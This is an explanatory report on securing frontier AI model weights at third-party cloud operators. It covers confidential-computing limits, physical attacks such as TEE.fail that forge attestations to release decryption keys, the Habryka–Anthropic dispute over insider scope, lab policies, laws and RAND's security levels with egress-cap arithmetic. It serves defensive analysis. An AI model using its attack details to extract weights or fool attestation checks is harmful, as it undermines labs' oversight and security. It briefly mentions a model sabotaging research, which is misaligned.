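The table compares the platforms as of late 2026. "Open" leaves undecided whether a protection exists.

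| Platform | Accelerator memory | Links between accelerators | Outside verification | Physical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | Access rules, no encryption | No NVLink encryption in the eight-GPU mode | Signed reports; partial study by Gu and colleagues | Covers taps on the CPU link; excludes opening the chip package |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Access rules, no encryption | Encrypted NVLink within a protected group | Signed reports | Can encrypt the CPU link; excludes most others |
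| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Open | Encrypted throughout the rack | Signed reports | Open |
| AWS Nitro (the host) | Covers host memory, which AWS staff have no designed way to read | Encrypted network traffic; accelerator links open | NCC Group's design review; signed reports from Nitro's enclaves | Outside NCC Group's review |
| AWS Trainium | AWS says its staff cannot see data sent to the chip; hardware protection open | Open | Open | Open |
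| Google TPU | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The open entries for Trainium and TPUs matter because both are important to Anthropic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback for accelerators without their own enclave, in which the hardware allows only the CPU's enclave to communicate with the accelerator. They warn that this is "not airtight" because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted, and that it also needs other safeguards on the accelerator, such as memory isolation. Before sending weights to either platform, a lab would need to know whether the chip has its own protection or depends on this fallback.

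### Physical attacks on protected memory

According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), chipmakers promise that an enclave will keep data secret even if an attacker fully controls the server's operating system. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that broke this promise. Each required physical access to place a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory.

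Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4, an older type of server memory. Both broke Intel's SGX, which protects single programs, and Battering RAM also broke AMD's SEV-SNP, the stronger version of SEV. TEE.fail followed a few weeks later. It worked on the newer DDR5 memory and broke SGX as well as TDX and SEV-SNP, the two CPU features that Nvidia's GPUs depend on.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment for under $1,000 with secondhand parts and simple soldering tools. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory location in the same way, so by watching for repeated patterns, they recovered the key that a fully updated Intel machine used to prove it was genuine. They also needed control of the machine's operating system.

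With that key, they could sign false attestations for any computer. They then passed Nvidia's check by presenting a real GPU attestation from a different machine as their own, while running programs with no protection.

They did not read weights out of a GPU, which would be harder because the memory is inside the same package as the processor, and opening the package is likely to destroy it. But a thief may not need to open it. If a lab's key service accepted the false attestation, it would send the key to an unprotected machine, where a thief with the encrypted file could decrypt the weights.

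Intel and AMD said their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. SecurityWeek reported that both companies published advisories, but SC Media reported that neither planned a fix. Intel told the researchers that a software update could not change how its current processors encrypt memory. The weakness will therefore last as long as the affected servers stay in use. Nvidia's protection is meant to hold even if someone taps the connection between CPU and GPU or removes a GPU from the server. But Gu and colleagues list more sophisticated physical attacks, such as probing the memory inside the package, as out of scope.

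Newer attacks on GPUs in 2026 needed no physical access. They used Rowhammer, in which a program reads parts of memory so often that bits change in neighboring parts. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes GeForge, which used an Nvidia RTX 3060 graphics card to take full control of the host computer. The researchers said it could do the same on the RTX 6000, a workstation card. In September, *GPUThor* (2026) extended Rowhammer to GPUs with error-correcting memory, which is supposed to repair changed bits.

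The RTX cards use a different type of memory from the accelerators that run frontier models, so these results don't transfer directly. The attacker also has to run a program on the GPU, so a lab that rents whole machines is less exposed to Rowhammer than to someone who can open the server.

### When the operator is the suspect

An outside hacker would find TEE.fail difficult to use, because they would have to enter a guarded building, find the right server, fit the equipment and keep it connected without anyone noticing. The operator's technicians, though, already have a reason to open servers and replace memory. The operator could also modify a machine before the lab used it, and it controls the cameras and the maintenance records. The attack also requires control of the host's operating system, which the operator has.

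Confidential computing is therefore most useful against remote attackers. An intruder who took over the control plane, or an administrator who misused a login, would find only encrypted weights outside the enclave. A technician working alone would have more difficulty getting the weights than the company would, since someone else might have to disable the alarms or supply the administrator's password. The protection is weakest against the whole company, or a government that can give it orders.

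Chuang and colleagues point out that chipmakers design server enclaves for data centers and rely on the operator for physical security, yet many customers buy them so that they don't have to trust the operator. AWS, for example, says in *Nitro System security in context* that it strictly controls access at the perimeter and at building entrances. Those controls stop strangers, but they don't protect customers from AWS itself, which decides whom to let in. Encryption alone therefore cannot settle the dispute over whether employees of Amazon, Google or Microsoft could take Claude's weights while chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats their enclaves are meant to stop.

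The protection also depends on who signs the attestation. At CoreWeave, a lab checks signatures from Nvidia and from Intel or AMD, none of which operates the data center. With Nitro, AWS designs the hardware, signs the attestation and operates the data center. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the provider has to guarantee that nobody has compromised its signing key. A lab that uses Nitro's attestation to keep AWS out is therefore still relying on AWS. Google would be in the same position with its TPUs.

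Such attestation is still useful. A large company can keep its signing keys away from its data center staff, so that a corrupt technician cannot forge a signature. Forgery would then take cooperation between several departments or an order from the company's leadership. Outside review also helps, though a design review like NCC Group's cannot rule out a secret exception that the company added later.

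One partial remedy is to check where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are starting to accept attestations only from processors in known secure data centers, or only from specific processors on an approved list. A lab could do the same, so that a forged attestation from a computer elsewhere would fail even if its signature were valid. But the lab would have to update the list whenever an operator replaced a server, and unless it inspected the sites, it would rely mainly on the operator to know which processors were where.

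### Several chips, several verification systems

A lab that runs the same model on Nvidia GPUs, Trainium and TPUs can't use a single check for all of them. An Nvidia server needs at least two attestations, one for the CPU and one for the GPU, and the lab should confirm that both come from the same machine. Nitro has its own attestation format and signing authority, and Google has a separate system, Confidential Space, for protected virtual machines. A lab that adds AMD accelerators, as OpenAI plans to do at TensorWave, has to assess AMD's protections too.

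For each platform, the lab needs software that checks the signatures, a current list of approved software and a way to reject hardware with known flaws. A mistake on any platform could release the key to a machine that should not have it. Frequent changes to the inference program make this harder, because every change produces new fingerprints. If Anthropic ships new versions of its inference server to all its clouds at once, it has to approve new fingerprints on each platform every time, or separate the small part that handles keys from the part that changes.

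When operators use the same type of hardware, one failure can also affect several of them. TEE.fail shows that an attacker can use a key from one Intel machine to vouch for any other computer. If a lab's key service accepted any genuine Intel processor, a key stolen at one operator, or from a server bought secondhand, could help an attacker impersonate a protected machine at another operator. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service. Using different processors at different operators would limit the damage, but the lab would have to maintain more attestation systems.

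Giving each operator its own encryption key limits what a thief can do with a stolen key, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key for too many copies. Separate keys do not protect the model if one platform leaks the unencrypted weights, because every operator hosts the same weights. A lab could keep its newest model on Vera Rubin racks with every connection encrypted and still lose it from an older Hopper server that also hosts it.

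Labs cannot easily avoid older hardware while machines are scarce. Colossus 1, for example, runs largely on Hopper GPUs, whose protected mode does not encrypt NVLink traffic, and a contract cannot add that encryption.

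## What labs have promised about their providers, and the dispute over it

Current hardware cannot fully prevent an operator from reading model weights on its own machines, so a lab's customers and the public depend partly on the lab's promises about its compute providers. The longest public dispute over such a promise concerns Anthropic's, and the central question was whether an Amazon or Google executive counts as an outsider.

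### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary framework that ties stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities. It groups the protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. In the May 2025 version, a model needed ASL-3 security if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

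Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not yet determined whether the model required it.

ASL-3 security meant being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and Anthropic specified which attackers it had in mind.

| Attackers in scope | Attackers out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and terrorist organizations | State programs that specifically target Anthropic |
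| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build attacks on unknown software flaws |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted methods | Insiders working for a state |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it |

The bottom right entry was new. Until May 14, 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision to a footnote. It explained the change in a changelog, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards) than through theft.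 It thought the "relatively small number of employees" able to steal a model did not change that risk much. For automated research, it was worried about a model sabotaging Anthropic's work from within, which doesn't require theft.

The 2025 policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". If Anthropic couldn't show that it met the standard, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling.

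### Habryka's argument

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. He had sent Anthropic an earlier version a month or two before, and published it on the day Anthropic announced that it would also use Microsoft's data centers. The argument has four premises:

1. Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for teams at its own cloud providers.
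2. Weights that need ASL-3 protection are in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers.
3. A senior executive at any of these companies could give a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

If all four are true, Anthropic was not keeping its promise, even if a theft was unlikely, because it had promised to withstand certain kinds of attacker without limiting this to those likely to try. Habryka did not think Anthropic had been especially reckless. He said he cared less about the security itself than about whether the policy meant anything.

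Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections cover all of Anthropic's deployments, including those in clouds, and that the company had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's support. Habryka later reported that Clinton had answered briefly, saying the May 2025 change on insiders dealt with the concern. But if that change puts a provider's executives out of scope, applying the same standard in every cloud doesn't protect the weights from them.

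Nobody from Anthropic disputed the second premise. Habryka inferred it from the long lists of cloud regions where customers could use Claude. Anthropic's February 2026 inventory lists Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both under ASL-3 protection, as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Availability doesn't prove that the weights are in a given building, because a cloud can forward requests elsewhere, as Microsoft does for some Claude models. The inference is safer for Amazon, because AWS itself runs the software that serves Claude on Bedrock. The inventory also includes versions of Claude for national security work that run in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a clearance. So more heavily guarded sites exist, but most customers' requests don't go to them.

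### Who counts as an insider

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, replied that the May 2025 change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. On this reading, a cloud executive with access to the machines counts as a sophisticated insider despite not working for Anthropic.

Habryka thought this reading of "insider" was too broad. Anthropic had attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees" and had addressed partners' environments in a separate clause. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. Under that reading, Anthropic could also give its weights to a competitor's chief executive without breaking its policy. Karnofsky cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which covers anyone with authorized access to an organization's resources,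 including vendors. He doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to weights, and thought that Anthropic's own staff made up most of the excluded group.

The policy's text supports Habryka on who the insiders were. The placement of the footnote favors his reading, and so does Anthropic's justification for the exclusion, which was that only a small number of *employees* could steal a model. That reasoning is much weaker if the group includes the staff of every data center operator. But Karnofsky's reading fits common usage in the security industry. The policy also let Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide the meaning of any wording that was unintentionally ambiguous.

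Later in the exchange Karnofsky narrowed his claim. He had thought "sophisticated insiders" meant people with authorized access to the weights, but Anthropic had written "access to systems that process model weights", and he wasn't sure why. A partner's employees who could physically reach the machines but weren't authorized to use the weights were therefore in scope. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said that the judgment wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

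This shifted most of the disagreement from what a word meant to how secure the machines were. If the promise covers theft by a technician or executive without authorization, Anthropic kept it only if such a person couldn't get the weights out. It was still unclear who at the cloud providers had authorization, and Habryka was surprised to learn that anyone there might.

### Whether physical access is enough

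One commenter responded to the third and fourth premises by citing AWS's Nitro system and NCC Group's favorable review of it. The commenter argued that Nitro's limits on AWS staff are built into the hardware, so no manager can waive them. The commenter used AWS as an example of any competent cloud provider, and concluded that physical access to a server does not amount to access to what is on it.

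That gives good assurance against an executive who orders an administrator to log in and copy the weights, but little against a team with tools and an open server, because NCC Group's review did not cover physical security. It also can't be assumed to hold for providers other than AWS, since each operator builds its own controls. Habryka replied that researchers have a long record of breaking into hardware they can handle freely. He added that Anthropic's own paper with Pattern Labs on confidential inference describes protections that most data centers did not yet have.

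The TEE.fail attack, published weeks earlier, partly supports Habryka's claim. The researchers defeated the processors' protections with cheap equipment, but they didn't read weights out of a GPU or test Trainium or Google's TPUs. "Without much difficulty" is therefore his estimate, which nobody has demonstrated on the machines that serve Claude.

A team might not need to open a server in a guarded hall. Habryka suggested that an operator could redirect a new deployment to a machine it had prepared, or make small changes to its access logs. He thought Anthropic probably couldn't access the cameras at these sites, and even if it could, it would have to trust the operator about where the servers and cameras were. But a large company divides such work among many people, so an executive would need several of them to cooperate and keep quiet.

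### Whether a cloud company would try

Karnofsky also didn't believe that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. The entrepreneur Max Hodak likewise told Habryka on social media that a theft would be a felony, and that the damage to Microsoft if anyone found out would far exceed what it could gain.

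Habryka largely agreed about the present. He guessed that there was about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year, and about a 50% chance that at least one had a team capable of it. As an example of a large company taking a similar risk, he cited Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests even though he thought it had less to gain.

He also described a situation in which theft might start to look profitable. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's value depends on having the best model, and that stealing Claude raises the company's chance of having it by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is then 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of the company's value. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the theft pays as long as discovery would cost the company less than 30% of its value, because 0.1 × 0.3 is also 3%. If the chance is 50%, the theft pays only if discovery would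 cost less than 6% of that value. Independent logs, and anything else that makes discovery more likely, therefore weaken the motive even if they don't block the theft. The calculation leaves out the risk to executives, who could go to prison over a gain that would mostly go to shareholders.

Anthropic's list of attackers included corporate espionage teams without any condition about how motivated they were. Motive therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic kept its promise, though it does affect how worried anyone should be.

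| Disputed point | Kind of dispute | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Are an operator's staff and executives insiders? | Wording | A definition from Anthropic that names them |
| Who at the operators has authorized access to weights? | Fact about the contracts | A count by job role, which an auditor could check |
| Could an operator's team extract the weights? | Hardware | A test in which hired experts, with the operator's full cooperation, try to steal a dummy model from a production machine |
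| Could they do it without Anthropic noticing? | Hardware and procedure | The same test, without warning the lab's security team |
| Would a cloud company try? | Motive | Little short of a caught attempt; contract penalties and access to logs would show how strong the deterrent is |

### What the policies require now

Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In the accompanying risk report, Anthropic again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". It again excluded them from its scope and included corporate espionage, and it did not address the employees of its cloud providers.

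Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4, but says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. This version no longer includes the clause about partners' environments. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to review major contracts for consistency with the policy, so a new hosting deal should at least get that review.

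Anthropic now reports its actual measures in risk reports, every three to six months. The February report lists ten controls on weights, many of them aimed at Anthropic's own staff and devices. A second employee must approve access, only approved Anthropic devices can sign in to systems that hold weights, and unapproved software cannot run on employees' computers. These controls would do little against an operator's technicians, who don't need an Anthropic laptop to reach a server. Other controls depend on the operator's cooperation. For example, Anthropic blocks copies to unapproved storage with the cloud's own policy tools, which the cloud provider administers. Limits on outgoing data could slow a theft over the network, but not someone who carries a drive out of the building. Anthropic lists physical attacks among the six kinds of threat it plans for, so it may have further protections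 that it hasn't published.

The August 2026 report acknowledges the problem more fully. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the document, Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing power from providers with "uneven security maturity". It also expects thieves to be more motivated as it closes off easier ways to get at a model's abilities, such as training a copy on Claude's answers. Anthropic says neither it nor any other frontier developer can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods. It lists the same kinds of controls as before, but redacted caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six.

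The same report shows that vendors' staff sometimes misuse their access. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to several Claude models, including Mythos Preview. They had access for about two weeks but did not get any weights.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed the new approach's extra transparency and thought it better to be honest about limits than to retain commitments that a company won't follow, but noted that the reports still rest largely on self-reporting. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticized weight security more bluntly. Anthropic has an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and thezvi thought its theft would be extremely bad, yet Anthropic still applies only ASL-3 precautions. An outside reviewer could settle more than either critic can, but version 3.4 requires Anthropic to give reviewers an almost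 unredacted report in only two cases. The first is when its models pass the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information, and the second is when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised less about hosts. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for strong security controls on models with "High" capability, including restricted access, supply-chain checks and independent audits, but has no separate rule for the companies that run OpenAI's machines. OpenAI's promise that nobody will enter its sites in partner countries without its approval is more specific, but covers only those sites.

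Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends security aligned with RAND's levels, from about SL2 for some weapons-related capabilities to about SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. It too has no separate rule for outside hosts, but this matters less because Google mostly uses its own data centers. The framework covers Google's own models, so it gives Anthropic and OpenAI no assurance about their weights on Google's machines.

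### When the host trains rival models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models that compete with Claude, so Anthropic already relied on rivals before it rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May 2026. SpaceX differs partly in its incentives. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic worth billions of dollars, so they would lose money if a theft damaged Anthropic. They also sell cloud services to thousands of other companies, which would have reason to leave if either provider stole from a customer. SpaceX has a much smaller cloud business to lose, and developing Grok is a main purpose of its AI division.

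SpaceX stands to lose about $3.1 billion a month in rent at full capacity. But from early 2027 Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX will be sure of only about $9.3 billion at any time. If Anthropic were about to leave anyway, the threat of losing its business would do little to deter SpaceX, and deterrence would depend mainly on the law and SpaceX's reputation.

A rival lab is also unusually able to profit from a theft without getting caught. It has the chips to run a stolen model and the engineers to understand it. It could study the architecture or use the model's answers to train its own model, without showing the stolen weights to anyone. A criminal group would have more trouble keeping its use of the model secret, since it would probably have to sell the weights or rent many machines.

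Anthropic gets less protection from the hardware at Colossus 1 than it would in a newer data center, because the site runs largely on older Hopper GPUs. SpaceX also built the site to train its own models, not to keep a customer's data from SpaceX. Anthropic would need SpaceX to restrict its employees in ways comparable to those AWS describes for Nitro, and an outside party to check that the restrictions work. Neither company has published the security terms of the lease. Anthropic can reduce the risk on its own by keeping its most capable models off the site, but it hasn't said which models run there.

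The old argument over who counts as a sophisticated insider also matters more here. If everyone with access to the machines counts, Anthropic's security goals don't cover threats from a direct competitor's engineers who work next to its model. If those engineers don't count, SpaceX could field the kind of corporate espionage team that Anthropic says it can resist. In version 3.4, Anthropic suggests that labs could stop treating each other as threats to their weights if a credible industry-wide safety regime bound them all. No such regime exists yet, so by Anthropic's reasoning SpaceX still counts as a threat.

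### Duties under law and agreement

A lab can rewrite its own voluntary policies, as Anthropic has done several times. Laws are harder to change, but the main AI laws put their duties on the company that develops a model rather than the one that hosts it.

| Rule | What it requires for weights | Does it bind the operator as a host? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Adequate security for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure | No, but the lab has to secure its sites, so it needs the operator's help |
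| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, which the lab must follow | No |
| White House Accord | Internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum internal controls | Two operators are among the six companies; whether this covers hosting is open |

The EU's rules are the most specific. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its "physical infrastructure". The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a recognized way to comply. A company that signs it must state which attackers it defends against, including insiders and outside non-state attackers. It should also keep a register of every device and location that stores weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, use confidential computing where appropriate, limit physical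 access to data centers, and regularly inspect them for unauthorized people or devices. It may use other measures if they achieve the same ends.

A lab can't inspect another company's data center without permission, so the code applies to operators indirectly, through whatever access and audit rights the lab can negotiate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also signed the code, but as developers of their own models, so their signatures don't cover Claude or GPT on their machines. NIS2, a more general EU cybersecurity law, binds cloud and data center companies directly. It requires them to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but has no special rules for model weights.

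California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by "internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of security, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow the published framework and making false or misleading statements. A dispute like Habryka's could therefore have legal consequences if it concerned that framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy is a different document, in which Anthropic says it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 separately.

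SB 53 requires a lab to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury, while the EU code requires it to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. In either case, the lab may find out only if the operator tells it. SB 53's protections for certain employees of AI developers who report dangers would not cover a technician at a company that only rents out machines.

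The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The companies will have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors should check, because minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027.

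The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Google and SpaceX host Claude, and an auditor who examined how SpaceX separates its own engineers from Anthropic's model could answer several of Habryka's questions. But the auditors may look only at how each company handles its own models. The six also exclude Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which all run machines for OpenAI and, except for Oracle, for Anthropic.

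## What the highest security levels require of every site

For each security level, RAND compiled a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimated to be the minimum needed to stop the type of attacker assigned to that level. Each level also includes every measure from the levels below it. The benchmarks cover training, research, internal use and public services. They also cover models that a separate organization runs independently, so they apply when a cloud provider runs the model for the lab. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to RAND's levels in their policies, but neither explains how a lab with five operators would reach the higher ones.

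Although none of the benchmarks limits the number of operators, the lower ones limit how many places may hold weights, and the higher ones set requirements for each site that few operators could meet.

### RAND's measures from SL2 to SL5

At SL2, a lab must keep weights on servers, never on laptops, and gather all copies on a limited number of systems where it can control and monitor access. RAND considers this critical because many other protections depend on it. The benchmark doesn't specify how many systems are allowed, and the limit applies to systems rather than companies, so a lab with five operators can comply if it knows where every copy is. The lab's security team must also check each new vendor against the lab's requirements. Ordinary clouds do well at this level, and RAND says their data centers satisfy the rule about guards and authorized entry.

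SL3 comes closest to limiting the number of operators, because it allows weights to be stored in only "a small number of centrally managed locations". RAND's examples are separate copies for training, research and production. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each new full copy, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make one. The approvers can authorize a batch of copies in advance, so a service can still grow. But a lab that used several regions at each of five operators would have trouble arguing that it kept its weights in a small number of locations.

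The other SL3 measures set standards for each site. Any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material needs security comparable to the lab's own. Machines that hold weights or keys can't also serve other organizations, and the cloud network must carry only sensitive data. RAND's example is AWS GovCloud, a set of regions for government work that is separate from standard AWS. RAND also wants the lab or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to guard the data center. This is hard to arrange at a rented site, where the operator often owns and guards the building.

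RAND also bars third-party services from accessing the weights at SL3, and at SL4 it bars third parties from the protected area around them. RAND can hardly have meant to exclude every outside operator, because it discusses cloud storage at both levels, but a literal reading would do so, since an operator's technicians have to maintain the machines. More plausibly, an operator may run the machines as long as nobody there can access the weights, which current hardware can't fully guarantee.

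At SL4, weights may be kept only in what RAND calls protected setups, which are physically separate from the outside world except for a few managed connections. A protected setup can be a single server or a whole data center. RAND explicitly allows a lab to have several, so SL4 sets standards for each site but doesn't limit the number of sites. The lab's hardware needs at least its own room. Even two people together can't enter without further approval, and nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines. Every connection passes through specialized hardware that can handle simple requests, such as a request to run the model, but can't run arbitrary programs.

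At SL4, RAND also requires confidential computing that protects against physical attacks, once it is available. RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs did not offer this, and attacks in 2025 showed that the CPUs they depend on did not either. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet its storage rules, although "a more boutique service" might. SL4 also requires a lab to vet its investors, which for Anthropic would include Amazon and Google, which run many of the machines it uses.

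Under RAND's SL5, a lab can store weights either on a completely isolated network or inside tamperproof modules that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights. RAND expected labs to use isolated networks for training and modules for serving customers, but it knew of no existing module of this kind. Each site also needs several armed guards. Nobody may work on the system alone, and staff must inspect the isolated machines about once a week for signs of tampering, such as drill holes and replaced cables.

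SL5 doesn't limit the number of sites either, but the cost of meeting its requirements rises with each one. A lab also needs eight independent layers of security, up from two at SL3 and four at SL4. Each layer has to protect the weights even if all the others fail. A lab with eight layers at four sites but only six at a fifth would not be at SL5, because the fifth site holds the same weights.

| Level | Measure | Does it limit the number of operators? | What it demands of each site |
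|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Copies on a limited number of systems | Only indirectly, with no figure | Access control and monitoring |
| SL3 | A small number of centrally managed locations | In practice, though with no figure | Approval for every full copy |
| SL3 | Suppliers as secure as the lab | No | Security comparable to the lab's |
| SL4 | Isolated storage | No, several protected setups are possible | A separate room and specialized connections |
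| SL4 | Hardware limits on output | Only if all sites share one allowance | A physical cap on outgoing data |
| SL4 | Confidential computing | No | Chips that resist physical attacks |
| SL5 | Complete network isolation | No | An isolated network, or modules that cannot output weights |

A site that fails many items on these lists is probably below the given level, but failing one item doesn't prove that it is, because the lab might reach the same protection another way.

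### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected area in a given time. It works because weights are large and most legitimate outputs, such as text, are small. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware to enforce the cap, for example a cable that can't carry data faster than the cap allows, so even an intruder who controlled every program at the site could not exceed it over the network.

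Take a model of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, behind a link with a cap of 1 megabit per second. A thief who used the whole link would need 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to copy the model. If five sites each held the model behind a link like this, a thief could take a different fifth from each and join the pieces afterwards. That would take about 19 days. In general, with S for the size of the model, n for the number of sites and r for the cap at each site:

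time to steal the model = S / (n × r)

RAND advises labs to assume that a thief will copy only 4 bits of each weight, because models still work fairly well at that precision. If the original file uses 16 bits per weight, the thief needs only a quarter of the data.

| Sites, each with a 1-megabit cap | Whole 1-terabyte file | 4-bit version | Cap per site that keeps the whole file safe for 93 days |
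|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 days | 23 days | 1 megabit per second |
| 2 | 46 days | 12 days | 0.5 megabits per second |
| 5 | 19 days | 5 days | 0.2 megabits per second |
| 10 | 9 days | 2 days | 0.1 megabits per second |

These times assume that the thief has access to every site at once, can choose which part of the file to take from each, uses the full capacity of every link and goes unnoticed throughout. A thief inside only one of five sites gains nothing from the other four. Breaking into five separate sites is much harder than breaking into one, unless a shared deployment pipeline reaches them all.

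The assumption that the theft would go unnoticed favors the thief, because customers would complain if stolen data filled the link. A thief who used only a tenth of the link's capacity would need about 926 days at one site, or about 185 days across five.

Caps are most useful when they leave time for someone to notice a theft. If a lab detects the theft after 30 days and cuts the links, a thief at one site has about a third of the file, but a thief at all five sites would have copied all of it 11 days earlier. Even a third may be too much. RAND warned that a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities if the model is a mixture of experts, a common design in which only some parts of the network process each token. It advised labs to assume that the part worth stealing is no more than a tenth of the file.

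The 1-megabit cap in this example is much looser than RAND's figures. At SL4, RAND suggests that no more than about 5% of the size of the weights should leave a protected setup in a year, though it called for more research on the threshold. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network. That includes anything people carry out, but not weights inside the tamperproof modules. The SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit for any model smaller than 12 terabytes, but a lab at SL5 also has to follow the SL4 rule.

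RAND doesn't specify whether several protected setups share one allowance. If each of 20 setups had its own 5% allowance, together they could send out the equivalent of the whole model in a year. A lab could avoid this by dividing a single allowance among its sites, as in the last column of the table, but each new operator would then reduce what the others could send.

That would be a serious problem for a lab with paying customers, because the answers it sends them count toward the same cap. If a token takes about four bytes, 13 kilobits per second carries roughly 400 tokens a second for the entire site, enough for four customers receiving 100 tokens a second each. Even the 1-megabit link would serve only about 300 customers at that rate. Compressing the text would help, and so would using a larger model, since the allowance grows with the size of the weights, but neither would come close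 to meeting the demand for ChatGPT or Claude.

RAND's experts had a heated debate about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and could be imposed without much effect on legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. The disagreement may partly reflect different uses of a model. A research site where staff read short summaries could probably manage with a tight cap on output, but a site that answers millions of people could not.

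A cap also protects better against remote intruders than against the operator, because the operator's technicians install the cables at a rented site and could add another one.

### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

The most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into building plans comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025 that brings together engineers and security staff from labs, data center companies and government. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its draft standard, version 0.1, in March 2026. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. They thank Anthropic's Jason Clinton and security chiefs from OpenAI and Fluidstack, among others, though this doesn't mean that those people endorse the text.

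Version 0.1 appears to be the latest. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists June 4, 2026 as the date of the last update but gives no new version number. The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *security architecture* still includes the physical limit on outgoing data.

The design has two areas, one inside the other. The outer area is a private network with no connection to the internet, where researchers and AI models write code and run experiments. It can include several data centers and offices, so engineers in San Francisco can work with machines elsewhere. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. (These are physical areas, much larger than the memory enclaves of confidential computing.)

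Each weight enclave has to be in a single facility. A lab may have enclaves at several facilities but may not connect them directly by network. Each enclave has a hardware cap on outgoing data, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. To copy its model to a new site, a lab would therefore have to send an encrypted drive or similar media there.

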